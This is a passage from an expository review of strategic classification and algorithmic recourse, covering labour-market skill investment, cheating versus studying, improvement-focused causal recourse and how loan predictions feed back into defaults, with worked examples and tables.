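A semi-synthetic check used real incomes and ages from a public credit-risk data set, with age in place of education. Góis and colleagues generated the hidden variable from each person's age, generated repayment from income and the hidden variable, and found the same patterns as before. But the simulated applicants could change their age, which real ones can't. If older people in the data earn more, the hidden variable is correlated with income, so the check may accidentally show that the results hold under a mild violation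 of the graph. Góis and colleagues didn't measure or vary this correlation.

The simulations also didn't cover whether a lender could find the right cutoff from its own records, or what happens when applicants differ in how much they are able to change. Every simulated applicant knows the rule and responds to it perfectly, and only once.

Real data gives some reason to keep non-causal features. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains. In every task, models using all the features were more accurate than those using only causal ones, both in the training domains and in new ones. Nastl and Hardt say this doesn't contradict the theory, and in their synthetic tests causal features did best only after a strong shift. *A Shift in Perspective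 on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that in these data the relation between several of the causal features and the outcome had itself changed, while some non-causal features stayed reliable, so the assumptions behind causal models didn't hold.

The differences between those domains weren't responses to a deployed model, so the study doesn't show what a lender should do about gaming. The lender needs to know how easily applicants can change each non-causal feature. A degree takes years, and few people would get one to qualify for a car loan. Education may therefore be safe to keep as a feature, at least if the lender checks certificates.

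## Skill and effort that the system never observes

In the lending examples, applicants changed their income or education directly. But applicants can't directly change their score on a programming test. They have to change something the system doesn't record, such as their skill, which then changes the recorded score.

### When people invest in the outcome itself

Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, study the case in which the hidden variable is the outcome. Their main example is a labour market model published by the economists Coate and Loury in 1993. A worker is skilled (Y = 1) or unskilled (Y = 0), and a test gives each worker a score X between 0 and 1. The employer hires everyone who scores above a bar θ and pays them a wage w. Becoming skilled has a cost c, which varies between workers, so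 it pays off if

w[P(X > θ | Y = 1) − P(X > θ | Y = 0)] > c.

The bracketed term is how much skill raises a worker's chance of being hired. The share of workers who become skilled, π(θ), is the share whose cost is below the left-hand side.

The graph is M → Y′ → X′, as it was for financial distress and overdrafts. Deployment therefore causes label shift, because it can change the share of skilled workers but not P(X | Y).

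In an invented example, the scores of skilled workers have density 2x and those of unskilled workers have density 2(1 − x). With a hiring bar of θ, being skilled then raises the chance of being hired by 2θ(1 − θ). If the wage is 1 and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is also π(θ), the share of workers who become skilled. A bar of 0 or 1 gives nobody a reason to train, because the employer hires everyone or no one. A score of 0.5 is equally likely for both kinds of worker, so the chance that someone with that score is skilled is π(θ), which is 32% if the bar is 0.2 and 50% if the bar is 0.5.

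This kind of shift is fairly easy to correct, because the employer can work out π from the scores alone. Skilled workers score ⅔ on average and unskilled workers ⅓, so the overall average is (1 + π)/3.

The correction fails if people can manipulate their scores, which adds the arrow M → X′ and lets P(X | Y) change. Suppose 40% of workers are skilled, and coaching raises the average score of the unskilled from 0.33 to 0.40. The overall average is then 0.507, and the employer would wrongly conclude that 52% are skilled. A hidden common cause of skill and scores also lets P(X | Y) change. If talent makes training easier and raises test scores, conditioning on Y′ opens the path M → Y′ ← talent → X′. A bar that makes training more worthwhile would then lead less talented people to train, and the average score of skilled workers would fall.

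### Employers who anticipate the response

Somerstep and colleagues compare two kinds of employer. A reactive employer keeps adjusting the hiring bar to suit the current workforce until the bar stops changing. An anticipating employer accounts for how the bar affects workers' training. Continuing the example, suppose a skilled hire is worth 2 to the employer and an unskilled hire costs 1.

| | Reactive | Anticipating |
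|---|---|---|
| Bar | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Workers who are skilled | 46% | 50% |
| Workers hired | 62% | 54% |
| Employer's average gain per worker | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Workers' average wage minus training cost | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Somerstep and colleagues prove that the workforce is more skilled under an anticipating employer than under a reactive one, and that the anticipating employer does at least as well, if the test is informative but imperfect and wages and payoffs meet certain conditions. They contrast this with the finding by Milli and colleagues that a more accurate classifier places a higher burden on the people it judges. But the contrast depends on using skill to measure workers' welfare. In the example, workers spend more on training under the anticipating employer, and fewer of them get jobs. Somerstep and colleagues also simulated a market with a continuous range of skill. Anticipating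 employers generally had more skilled workers, but workers were better off on average under reactive employers.

Coate and Loury designed their model to explain discrimination between groups that don't differ in ability. In the example, a reactive employer could use a bar of 0.37 for one group and 1 for another. Nobody in the second group gets hired, so nobody trains, and the data match the employer's belief that none of them are skilled. In this example, a few skilled workers in that group would be enough for retraining to move the bar away from 1. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an anticipating employer leaves little or no gap in skill between such groups if, among other conditions, the test separates skilled from unskilled workers almost perfectly. This benefit disappeared in simulations where employers competed over wages and the groups had different training costs.

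### Learning the response from several deployments

An anticipating employer needs to know how many people will train at each bar. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* estimates this by adding a node A to the causal graph for the action each person takes. Deployment affects the features X and outcome Y only through A, so P(X, Y | A) stays fixed. The actions can then include coaching as well as training, even though coaching changes P(X | Y).

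Each person picks the action with the greatest benefit after subtracting a personal cost that the employer doesn't know. In the hiring model, the employer tries several bars, calculates how much each one rewards skill, and records how many people train. The employer then fits a rising curve through these points to estimate the distribution of training costs. In the example above, bars of 0.1 and 0.9 reward skill equally, so the employer can predict the response to one from the response to the other.

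People don't need to be rational, because the random costs can represent any pattern in which an action becomes more common as its advantage grows. The harder requirement is that a short list of actions must account for all of deployment's effects. Any distribution map fits the framework if A is defined as all of X and Y, but then the assumption doesn't restrict the map. The employer must also know how people score after each action, including coaching, or have enough data to estimate it.

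The evidence so far is proofs and simulations. With two actions and the simplest way of fitting the curve, the total excess loss over n deployments grows roughly as n to the power ¾. Halving the average excess loss therefore takes about 16 times as many deployments, and few employers change their hiring rule that often.

### Bounds for a single deployment

Chen and colleagues consider developers who can't experiment like this and have only the old data. They bound how much worse a classifier trained on those data could do than the best possible choice. Let h_S be the classifier with the fewest errors on the old data, and h_T the one with the fewest errors on the distribution that it brings about. Under covariate shift, Chen and colleagues prove that the extra error from deploying h_S is at most

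√(error of h_T on the old data) × (SD of ω for h_S + SD of ω for h_T),

where ω(x) is the new share of people with features x divided by the old share, and SD is the standard deviation over the old data.

The bound can be very loose. When the programming course accounted for the whole difference in success, the share of certificate holders rose from 50% to 70%. The ratio ω is then 1.4 for holders and 0.6 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The company's rule was wrong in 25% of the old cases, so the bound is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percentage points. The true extra error is zero, because the company's rule is also the best rule after deployment.

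For label shift, they also prove a lower bound. If deployment changes the share of positive cases from p to p′, the classifier's error on either the old data or the new data must be at least

|p − p′| × (1 − |true positive rate − false positive rate|) / 2.

In the bank's overdraft example, the share of customers in distress rose from 10% to 20%. A rule that predicts distress from an overdraft has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so the bound is 1.5%. The rule's actual error rate is 11% before deployment and 12% after.

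Each bound is only as believable as the graph it assumes. The covariate shift bound fits M → X′ → Y′, and the label shift bound fits M → Y′ → X′, in both cases without hidden common causes or other arrows from M. Many real records fit neither graph. Suppose, for example, that an employer records a degree, which builds skill, and a test score, which results from skill. If applicants respond to the model by practising at home, the success rate changes among people with the same degree and score, and so does the mix of degrees among skilled people.

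Chen and colleagues motivate label shift with a model from evolutionary game theory in which people copy whoever is successful. The share of people in a class grows in proportion to its "fitness", which in their worked example is the fraction of its members that the classifier labels correctly. Unqualified people therefore count as successful when the classifier correctly rejects them, which seems an odd reason for others to copy them. The gaps in their experiments stayed within the bounds, but all the responses were simulated.

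### One score with two hidden parents

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* gives the example of students who want to get into college. They can raise their exam scores by working hard or by cheating, for instance by paying someone else to sit the exam. The score has two hidden parents:

qualification ← study → exam score ← cheating

Some people earned the programming certificate by studying and others by memorising leaked answers. The college faces the same problem because it can't tell from the score which of the two happened.

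The paper models cheating and studying as gambles instead of labelling the score as causal or non-causal. Each unqualified person chooses between them, knowing their own costs but not the score they will get. Those who cheat get a score drawn from the distribution for qualified people, but the college catches and rejects them with probability ε. Those who study become qualified with probability q, and their scores then follow the same distribution. If they don't become qualified, their scores improve slightly.

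Suppose that 80% of qualified people and 40% of those who studied without success pass the bar, and that q = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. Someone who studies gets in with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, and someone who cheats gets in with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If admission is worth 1, a student will therefore cheat unless cheating costs them at least 0.04 more than studying. If the college caught half of all cheats, a cheat's chance of admission would fall to 0.40.

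In this model, P(X | Y = 1) stays the same, because people who become qualified get scores like those of people who were already qualified. P(X | Y = 0) changes, because the unqualified group now includes successful cheats and people who studied and failed. If studying always worked and nobody cheated, the result would be label shift, as in the labour market model.

Raising the bar can make cheating more common. If q + ε is at least 1, the share who cheat always rises with the bar, because studying loses its advantage when hardly anyone gets in. If q + ε is below 1, the share first rises and then falls. When outcomes were fixed, the best response to gaming was to raise the bar. When studying can change outcomes, the paper proves that a college that anticipates how applicants will respond should set a lower bar than one that doesn't, as long as studying succeeds often enough and some bar would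 lead at least half of the unqualified to study.

In a test using real distributions of US credit scores and simulated behaviour, with q = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, anticipating applicants' responses reduced cheating among unqualified applicants from 51% to 28% for Black applicants and from 33% to 21% for white applicants. Giving 1.5 times as much weight to successful improvement reduced these shares to 15.5% and 14%, with only a small loss to the lender.

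The model doesn't distinguish the effects of individual features. People who cheat or improve take on a whole new set of features at once, so the model can't help a college decide whether to drop essays or keep exam scores. It also assumes that every unqualified person either studies or cheats. To use it, a college would have to estimate q, ε and the costs, and the paper proposes controlled experiments for this. Those experiments could also reveal much of the causal graph that the model was supposed to replace.

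### When one feature changes another

Recorded features can also affect each other. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose diet affects their cholesterol, which affects their risk of heart disease. Both features are causal, but a doctor may prefer that the patient eat better instead of taking medication. The distinction between causal and non-causal features doesn't capture this preference.

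Each arrow in their graph has a weight. One feature's total effect on another is the sum, over all directed paths from the first to the second, of the product of the weights along each path. Suppose one unit of better diet improves cholesterol by 0.5 and blood pressure by 0.6, and a rule adds up the two measurements. That unit of diet raises the score by 1.1, although the rule doesn't use diet, while a unit of medication for either condition raises it by 1.

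How the patient allocates effort depends on the cost function. If every unit of effort adds the same cost, the patient puts all of it into diet. If the cost is the Euclidean length of the effort vector, the same total effort has a lower cost when it is spread out, so the patient divides it between diet and the two medications in the ratio 1.1 : 1 : 1.

Efthymiou and colleagues applied this to eight risk factors for heart disease. Four were habits (alcohol, diet, physical activity and smoking), and four were conditions (diabetes, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and obesity). Each rule they considered scores a single condition. If total effort is measured by its straight-line (Euclidean) length, their figures imply that a patient who knows the rule mostly changes habits. The ratio of the length of effort put into habits to the length of all effort ranges from 0.78 for the cholesterol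 rule to 0.85 for the blood pressure rule.

This result depends on the assumed costs. The largest effect of any habit on the scored condition is 0.86, while treating the condition directly has an effect of 1. If costs were additive and equal for every feature, patients would choose treatment alone. The weights are also questionable because they come from a survey that asked experts how likely each link was to be causal, so they measure agreement that an effect exists, not its size.

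In the simulations, patients wanted to pass with at least a given probability but weren't sure how much weight the rule gave each condition. As this uncertainty grew, they put less effort into habits relative to treatment under all four rules. Diet affects all four conditions, so its effect on the score depends on four uncertain weights, and the variance of that effect is about 2.9 times the variance for treating one condition. Doubts about the graph can have a similar effect, because a patient who isn't sure that diet lowers cholesterol has less reason to rely on it. A doctor who wants patients to change their habits may do better to explain both the rule and how habits affect the conditions.

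### Asking a language model what to change

Someone who doesn't know the rule might ask a chatbot for advice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared the advice of three OpenAI models with the theoretical best response in five settings, each with 1,000 simulated people whose features came from real data sets. The language models had to say how much effort each person should put into each feature, taking costs into account, without seeing the decision rule. The simulated people followed the advice exactly. The theoretical best response was based on the actual rule, a logistic regression.

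The table gives the average rise in people's scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable proxy, at least on average, for people who follow language models' advice. But similar gains can come from different changes. In the hiring example, the theory predicted that applicants would put nearly all their effort into computer skills (0.99) and slightly reduce education (−0.07), whereas GPT-5 recommended 0.68 for computer skills and 0.38 for education. The theory also predicted the same changes for everyone, while the language models' advice varied from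 person to person.

Loan approval is a clear exception. The theoretical response was mainly to take out more real estate loans (0.86), which Xie and colleagues class as a non-causal feature. GPT-5's advice was to reduce debt and earn more, with almost no change in real estate loans. Its average advice was farther from the theoretical response than doing nothing (1.15 compared with about 1). The advice is sensible for someone who can't see the rule, and the result suggests that some kinds of gaming require knowing what the rule rewards.

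It is harder to tell whether the advice made people better borrowers. The theoretical response also lowered monthly income, so the fitted rule must have counted a higher income against borrowers. When Xie and colleagues used the same function to measure true qualification, following GPT-5's advice made people slightly less qualified (−0.002). With a neural network instead, the same advice produced the largest improvement of any method (0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response). Both functions were fitted to old records, and neither shows what happens when a borrower really earns more.

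For public assistance, the advice from all three language models was that people should put most of their effort into lowering their income. Income is a causal feature because it helps determine eligibility, so becoming poorer counts in the study as an improvement in qualification.

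## Advice to rejected applicants

An organisation can tell people directly what its decision rule rewards, whereas a chatbot has to guess. This kind of advice, called algorithmic recourse, tells a rejected applicant what to change to succeed next time. König and colleagues ask whether it still works after many people have followed it and the organisation has refitted its model to the new data.

The running example is a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or an active GitHub profile. A degree makes people more qualified, whereas GitHub activity only reflects how qualified they are. The current model would accept a rejected applicant who acquired either one, so the company could recommend either. But a degree takes years, and the company may be using a different model by the time the applicant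 reapplies.

### A graph with an action node

Let Y be whether the applicant is qualified, C the recorded causes of Y, such as a degree, and E the recorded effects of Y, such as GitHub activity. A is the action the applicant takes between applications, and C′, E′ and Y′ are the same variables when the applicant reapplies.

| Part of the graph | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Before the advice | C → Y → E |
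| Choice of action | C → A ← E |
| After the advice | A → C′, A → E′ and C′ → Y′ → E′ |
| Unobserved causes that last | Y ← U_Y → Y′ and E ← U_E → E′ |

The action A depends on the old features because the model uses them to decide whom to reject and the advice method uses them to choose a recommendation. Accepted applicants change nothing, and König and colleagues assume that every rejected applicant follows the advice exactly. The action sets some features to new values and leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged. In this graph, the deployment node M would point to A, and all of M's effects on applicants would pass through A.

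When people reapply, the company refits its model on a mixture of old and new data:

P_mix(X, Y) = α · P(X, Y) + (1 − α) · P(X′, Y′ | rejected the first time).

X is the set of all recorded features, and α is the weight of the old data. The refitted model accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified, according to this mixture, is at least a fixed threshold. Advice is performatively valid if, for every α, the refitted model accepts everyone whose features the original model would have accepted. An applicant who followed the advice is then accepted no matter how many others also followed it.

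Advice stays valid if A is independent of Y′ given X′. This is the deployment-node test with A in place of M. Suppose 60% of applicants with features x used to be qualified, and the threshold is 50%. If 60% of the people who reach x by following advice are also qualified, the refitted model gives x the same score as before. If only 30% of them are, the score falls, and it drops below the threshold once those who followed advice make up more than a third of the applicants at x.

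The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Advice also stays valid if the people who follow it have better outcomes than others with the same x, or if their outcomes are worse but still above the threshold.

### Two paths that break the advice

König and colleagues prove that if there are no hidden common causes, only two kinds of path can make advice invalid.

Advice can fail even if it only recommends changing a cause, because the path A ← E ← Y ← U_Y → Y′ is open when the choice of action depends on effects of the outcome. In the earlier example of the degree and autonomy, which contains this path, the people who got a degree after the company rejected them for their lack of GitHub activity tended to have low autonomy. Only 18% of them became qualified, compared with 55% of the original degree holders. With a threshold of 50%, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree, including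 the original holders, who never needed advice, once the newcomers make up more than about 14% of degree holders.

The other path is A → E′ ← Y′, which is open when the action changes an effect of the outcome. E′ is a collider on this path, and the refitted model conditions on it. König and colleagues illustrate this with patients in a closed psychiatric facility who apply to spend a day outside. The decision depends on a general score C and a quick examination E of the patient's mood that day:

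Y = C + U_Y and E = Y + U_E.

C, U_Y and U_E are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Higher values mean a safer patient, and a patient is safe to go out if Y is at least 0. The probability of this is

P(Y ≥ 0 | C, E) = Φ((C + E)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a threshold of 50%, the model approves anyone for whom C + E is at least 0.

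Suppose the advice is always to give different answers in the examination. A rejected patient with C = −1 gives answers that raise E to 1. Before the advice, half of the patients with these values were safe. But coached answers carry no information about the patient, so if U_Y (the weather, say) is different every day, only Φ(−1), or 16%, of the coached patients are safe. The refitted model therefore rejects patients with these values. It also rejects everyone else with a negative C who followed the advice. In total, these patients make up about 80% of those who were rejected before the advice.

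If U_Y and U_E stay the same instead, the advice fails for all of them. Each of these patients had less than a 50% chance of being safe before changing their answers, and the new answers did not improve that chance.

### Three kinds of advice

König and colleagues compare three methods, each of which looks for the cheapest change that meets some condition.

| Kind of advice | Condition that the change must meet | Features it may change |
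|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The current model accepts the new features | Any |
| Causal recourse | The current model probably accepts the applicant, allowing for side effects of the change | Any |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) | The applicant is probably qualified | Causes of the outcome |

Advice to a rejected applicant can be wrong if it ignores the side effects of following it. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that requires an applicant's income to exceed their spending by at least 1. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 falls short by 0.5, so the advice from a counterfactual explanation would be to earn 0.5 more. But if people spend half of any extra income, this applicant needs to earn 1 more, and if they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

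Causal recourse gets this right, but it still aims only to change the model's decision, so it will recommend more GitHub commits if they are the easiest way to pass. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) proposed aiming to improve the outcome instead. ICR never recommends changing an effect of the outcome, because that would take effort without making the applicant more qualified.

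Causal recourse and ICR each have two versions. The individualised version uses the full structural equations to estimate what a change would do for a particular applicant, given everything on record about them. The subpopulation version, from *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), needs only the causal graph. It estimates the average effect among people who match the applicant on the features the change can't affect.

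The two versions of ICR can give different recommendations. In the example of the degree and autonomy, suppose ICR must give applicants at least a 50% chance of being qualified. The subpopulation version would recommend the degree, because 55% of all people would be qualified if they had one. The individualised version wouldn't, because it would account for the applicant's empty GitHub profile and estimate an 18% chance.

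### What the guarantee assumes

Only ICR has a guarantee of performative validity. It never intervenes on effects, which removes the arrow A → E′ and therefore the second path. But the first path stays open as long as the model uses effects to decide whom to reject. König and colleagues prove the guarantee under either of two assumptions about the unobserved causes. They say at one point that ICR's validity holds "without additional assumptions", but their example of the degree contradicts this.

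One assumption is that U_Y and U_E are drawn afresh before people reapply. An applicant's old GitHub activity then adds no evidence about their later qualification beyond what the new features show. Redrawing is believable for the weather but not for autonomy.

The other is that U_Y and U_E stay the same and the recorded features reveal the same information about them before and after the change. In the psychiatric example, E − C always equals U_Y + U_E. If a patient's general score C rises by 1, E rises by 1 too, so E − C doesn't change and the old features reveal nothing that the new ones don't. This holds for all linear models with additive noise and for some with multiplicative noise. It fails for the degree because everyone with a degree has an active GitHub profile, so the new features don't reveal what the old ones did about autonomy.

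Many real cases probably fall in between. Plečko and colleagues describe students who fail an exam and retake it two weeks later after going to office hours. Their ability is the same, but their sleep and stress may be different. Neither proof covers this case, and the first path can open again even in a linear model. Suppose that ability and luck on the day both have mean 0 and variance 1, and that on the first attempt a student scores 1 below what their preparation predicts, and on the second attempt 1 above it. The second result alone gives an estimate of 0.5 for the student's ability, but the two results together give an estimate of 0. Students who retake the exam are therefore weaker, on average, than others with the same preparation and score. Plečko and colleagues propose methods that use records of the same people before and after they act to learn how strongly the two periods are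 linked.

Both proofs also assume that there are no hidden common causes, such as carefulness in the bank's graph of debt and default.

If the model itself ignored effects, both paths would close without any assumption about U_Y and U_E. König and colleagues point out that this could make the model much less accurate, and that the people giving the advice may not control the model.

The 2022 paper also gives a lower bound on the chance of acceptance. If an applicant who follows the advice becomes qualified with probability γ and the threshold is t, the model accepts them with probability at least

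(γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 95% and t = 50%, the bound is 90%. For the individualised version, the bound requires a model that also uses the applicant's old features and the action they took.

### Simulated applicants

An earlier simulation study, *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), tested whether repeated recourse changes the data and the model. According to slides by Dobiczek (2025), a co-author, the study found that leading methods cause substantial shifts in both.

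König and colleagues tested their theory in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the outcome, and the unobserved causes stayed the same between the two periods. In every run, they generated advice for 5,000 rejected applicants (1,000 in the college setting) and calculated what would happen if the applicants followed it. They used half of these applicants to refit the model, with post-advice data making up a third of the refitting data, and the other half to measure acceptance. The table gives the fall in the acceptance rate, in percentage points averaged over ten runs, when the refitted model replaced the original one. Ranges cover the individualised and subpopulation versions.

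| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | 94 | 90–93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | 88 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | 1 | 1–16 | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades | 81 | 79–81 | 0 |

A shift can occur without invalidating the advice. In the setting with nonlinear relations and multiplicative noise, the chance of a good outcome at given features fell by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points among people who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. This drop seldom took them below the threshold, except under individualised causal recourse.

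ICR kept its acceptance rate even in the three artificial settings that neither proof covers. In the cubic setting, the individualised version did shift P(Y | X), but the shift favoured applicants, by 21 points on average. The college result adds less evidence than it seems to, because the researchers simulated the applicants from linear equations with additive noise fitted to the real data, and the theory already guarantees that ICR is valid in such a model.

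The large falls for the other two methods also depend on how König and colleagues set up the experiments. They made effects easier to change than causes to bring out the differences between methods. The experiments therefore show what happens when advice targets effects, but not how often it would do so in practice.

### What applicants pay for advice that lasts

Applicants usually have to do more to follow ICR. The 2022 paper compared the methods on four simulated data sets. The table shows the individualised versions, with a 95% target probability of acceptance for causal recourse and of a good outcome for ICR.

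| Data set | Causal recourse: good outcome | Cost | ICR: good outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | 0% | 0.11 | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 0% | 0.54 | 95% | 1.97 |
| Three features, one of them an effect | 23% | 2.18 | 96% | 3.32 |
| Three features, all causes | 49% | 2.44 | 95% | 4.08 |

For programming skill, ICR cost about 100 times as much, but this ratio mostly reflects the researchers' assumptions. They set the cost at 5 for one more unit of education or experience and at 0.0001 for one more GitHub commit. The last row is more informative because every feature there is a cause and has the same cost per unit. ICR still cost 1.7 times as much because its target was a 95% chance of a good outcome, while causal recourse only had to get people past a 50% threshold.

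The easier advice may stop working once the model changes. In a simplified version of the Covid example, a hospital's model turns away visitors with symptoms, and the advice from causal recourse is to suppress the symptoms, for instance with cough drops. After a refit on equal amounts of old and new data, the model rejects all unvaccinated visitors, with or without symptoms. The advice then works only for people who happened to be vaccinated, about 13% of those who received it.

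An organisation could promise to honour its old advice whatever the new model predicts. The 2022 paper objects that, when the advice doesn't improve the outcome, this promise is "a binding commitment to misclassification". Some applicants want to challenge a decision rather than improve. An applicant rejected because of their country of origin learns more from a counterfactual explanation that reveals this than from advice to get vaccinated.

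ICR's advantage depends on having the right graph. If a company wrongly believes that GitHub activity makes people more qualified, ICR can recommend more commits, just as the other methods do. The 2022 paper acknowledges that causal graphs are rarely available in practice and that hidden common causes are difficult to rule out. The methods had the correct causal model in both sets of experiments, so the results don't show how quickly the advice gets worse as the graph becomes less accurate.

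Later work extends the theory but still takes the graph as given. König and colleagues consider a single round of advice and refitting. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study repeated rounds with a linear model and prove that the model converges if people's responses are weak enough. In simulations with partly synthetic loan data, full retraining failed to converge when responses were strong, but with Taiwanese credit card data it converged at every strength they tried. They estimated the size of the effect along each arrow by regressing features on their assumed causes, so an error in the graph would carry over into the advice.

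Even perfect advice can fail if places are limited. König and colleagues keep the threshold fixed, but Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers organisations that can accept only a fixed share of applicants. Suppose a college has 20 places for 100 applicants and tells 30 of those it rejects how to reach the lowest admitted score. If all 30 reach exactly that score and the original 20 reapply, 50 candidates compete for 20 places, and at most a few of the 30 can get in. This happens even if the advice made all 30 more qualified and the scoring model never changed. Jabbari's method therefore selects both whom to advise and how far above the old threshold they should aim. In tests on four real and two synthetic data sets, setting a personal target for each rejected applicant could get more of them accepted than setting a common target, but it required more effort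 from them.

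## Interest rates and default: predictions that change the outcome

In most cases so far, people responded to a model by changing their features. Interest rates based on predicted risk can instead change the outcome directly. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang ask whether a bank can use its own records to predict how a new model would affect defaults.

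### The prediction as a mediator

Their graph has three variables, the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y:

X → Ŷ → Y and X → Y

Ŷ is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. The deployed model is the rule that turns X into Ŷ, so the deployment node M has a single arrow, M → Ŷ.

The missing arrows are strong assumptions. Omitting an arrow from M to X assumes that applicants don't change their finances to get a better score, and that the same kinds of people borrow whichever model the bank uses. Omitting a direct arrow from M to Y assumes that two models that give a borrower the same prediction have the same effect on that borrower. The graph also assumes that Ŷ and Y have no hidden common cause, which is believable if software computes Ŷ from recorded features alone, but not if loan officers adjust the score after meeting the applicant.

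One person's prediction also can't affect another person's outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a kind of locality, because changing the model's output for one set of features has no effect on people with other features. They note that car navigation doesn't easily fit this description, presumably because each driver's travel time depends on where the system sends other drivers.

In this graph, the relation between features and outcome depends on the model in use:

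P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Ŷ = ŷ) · P(Ŷ = ŷ | X),

where the sum runs over the possible predictions. The first factor describes how borrowers respond to a prediction, and the second describes the bank's model. Suppose people with certain features default 10% of the time at the standard interest rate and 16% of the time at the high rate. If the old model gave all of them the standard rate, the bank's records contain a default rate of 10%. If the new model gives them all the high rate, it becomes 16%, although neither the borrowers nor their features have changed.

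Conditioning on X leaves the path M → Ŷ → Y open, but conditioning on both X and Ŷ blocks it. The quantity that stays the same from one model to the next is therefore

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if the bank sets their prediction to ŷ. A bank that knew this function could enter a new model's predictions and calculate the resulting defaults before deploying it.

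### The error from changing models

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate how wrong a bank can be if it ignores the effect of its predictions. Suppose that

Y = g(X) + αŶ + noise,

where Y is the share of a loan that the borrower fails to repay, g(X) is the direct effect of the features, and α is the strength of the prediction's effect. The best forecast from records collected under the old model is g(x) + α·f_old(x). Under the new model, the average outcome is g(x) + α·f_new(x). The forecast is therefore off by α times the difference between the two models' predictions. With squared loss, the extra error is

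α² × the average of (f_new(x) − f_old(x))².

If α is 0.5 and the two predictions typically differ by 0.2, the extra error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.1, or a tenth of the loan. Collecting more data under the old model won't reduce the extra error. It is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models always make the same predictions.

### Why recorded predictions are not enough

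Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that recorded predictions are often not enough to solve this problem by "predicting from predictions", their term for training a second model to forecast Y from both X and Ŷ.

Most deployed models are deterministic, so everyone with the same features gets the same prediction. The bank therefore never sees what happens when people with the same features get different predictions. Let x be a borrower's debt burden on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the true relation is Y = 0.2x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model predicts ŷ = 0.4x. Every outcome in the records then equals 0.4x, apart from noise. At least three formulas fit these records equally well, but they give different outcomes under a new model that predicts 0.2x.

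| Formula | Average loss under the old model | Average loss under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x + 0.5ŷ (the true relation) | 0.4x | 0.3x |
| 0.4x (predictions have no effect) | 0.4x | 0.4x |
| ŷ (predictions always come true) | 0.4x | 0.2x |

In this example, the old model's predictions cause half of the bank's losses. The bank has no reason to suspect a problem from the model's track record, because the predictions are perfectly accurate on average.

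### Three ways to separate the effects

Borrowers with the same features must get different predictions, or the bank must know something about the form of the relation.

Randomising the predictions needs the fewest assumptions. If the bank adds random noise to each prediction, it can compare similar borrowers who got different predictions. It can then estimate the results of any new model, as long as the old model with noise could have made the same predictions for borrowers with the same features. Some organisations already add such noise to protect privacy. The bank can instead randomise the interest rate if it records the rate and predictions affect default only through the rate.

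A deterministic model can be enough if it is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose the true relation is still Y = 0.2x + 0.5ŷ, but the deployed model predicts ŷ = 0.2x² + 0.2x. The outcomes in the records then follow

0.2x + 0.5(0.2x² + 0.2x) = 0.3x + 0.1x².

The bank fits a formula of the form ax + bŷ, which equals (a + 0.2b)x + 0.2bx². Matching the x² term requires b = 0.5, and matching the x term then requires a = 0.2. The bank recovers the true relation because the x² term can only come from the prediction.

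This reasoning depends on knowing that the direct effect of debt is linear. If debt had the effect 0.3x + 0.1x² and predictions had none, the records would look the same. The general result also assumes that the effects of X and Ŷ are additive and that the effect of Ŷ is linear. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect the condition on complexity to hold often, because modern machine learning models have so many parameters. But a flexible model trained on plenty of data from a simple relation should closely match that relation, leaving little extra curvature to exploit.

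The bank can also estimate the effect of a higher rate by comparing borrowers on either side of a threshold, since many decisions are discrete. Suppose it charges a higher rate to everyone with a risk score of at least 50, and the default rate jumps from 20% just below that score to 26% just above it. Borrowers with scores of 49.9 and 50.1 are nearly identical, so the jump of 6 percentage points is probably the effect of the higher rate. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that everything else that affects default changes smoothly at the threshold, which could fail if applicants near 50 know how to lower their score a little.

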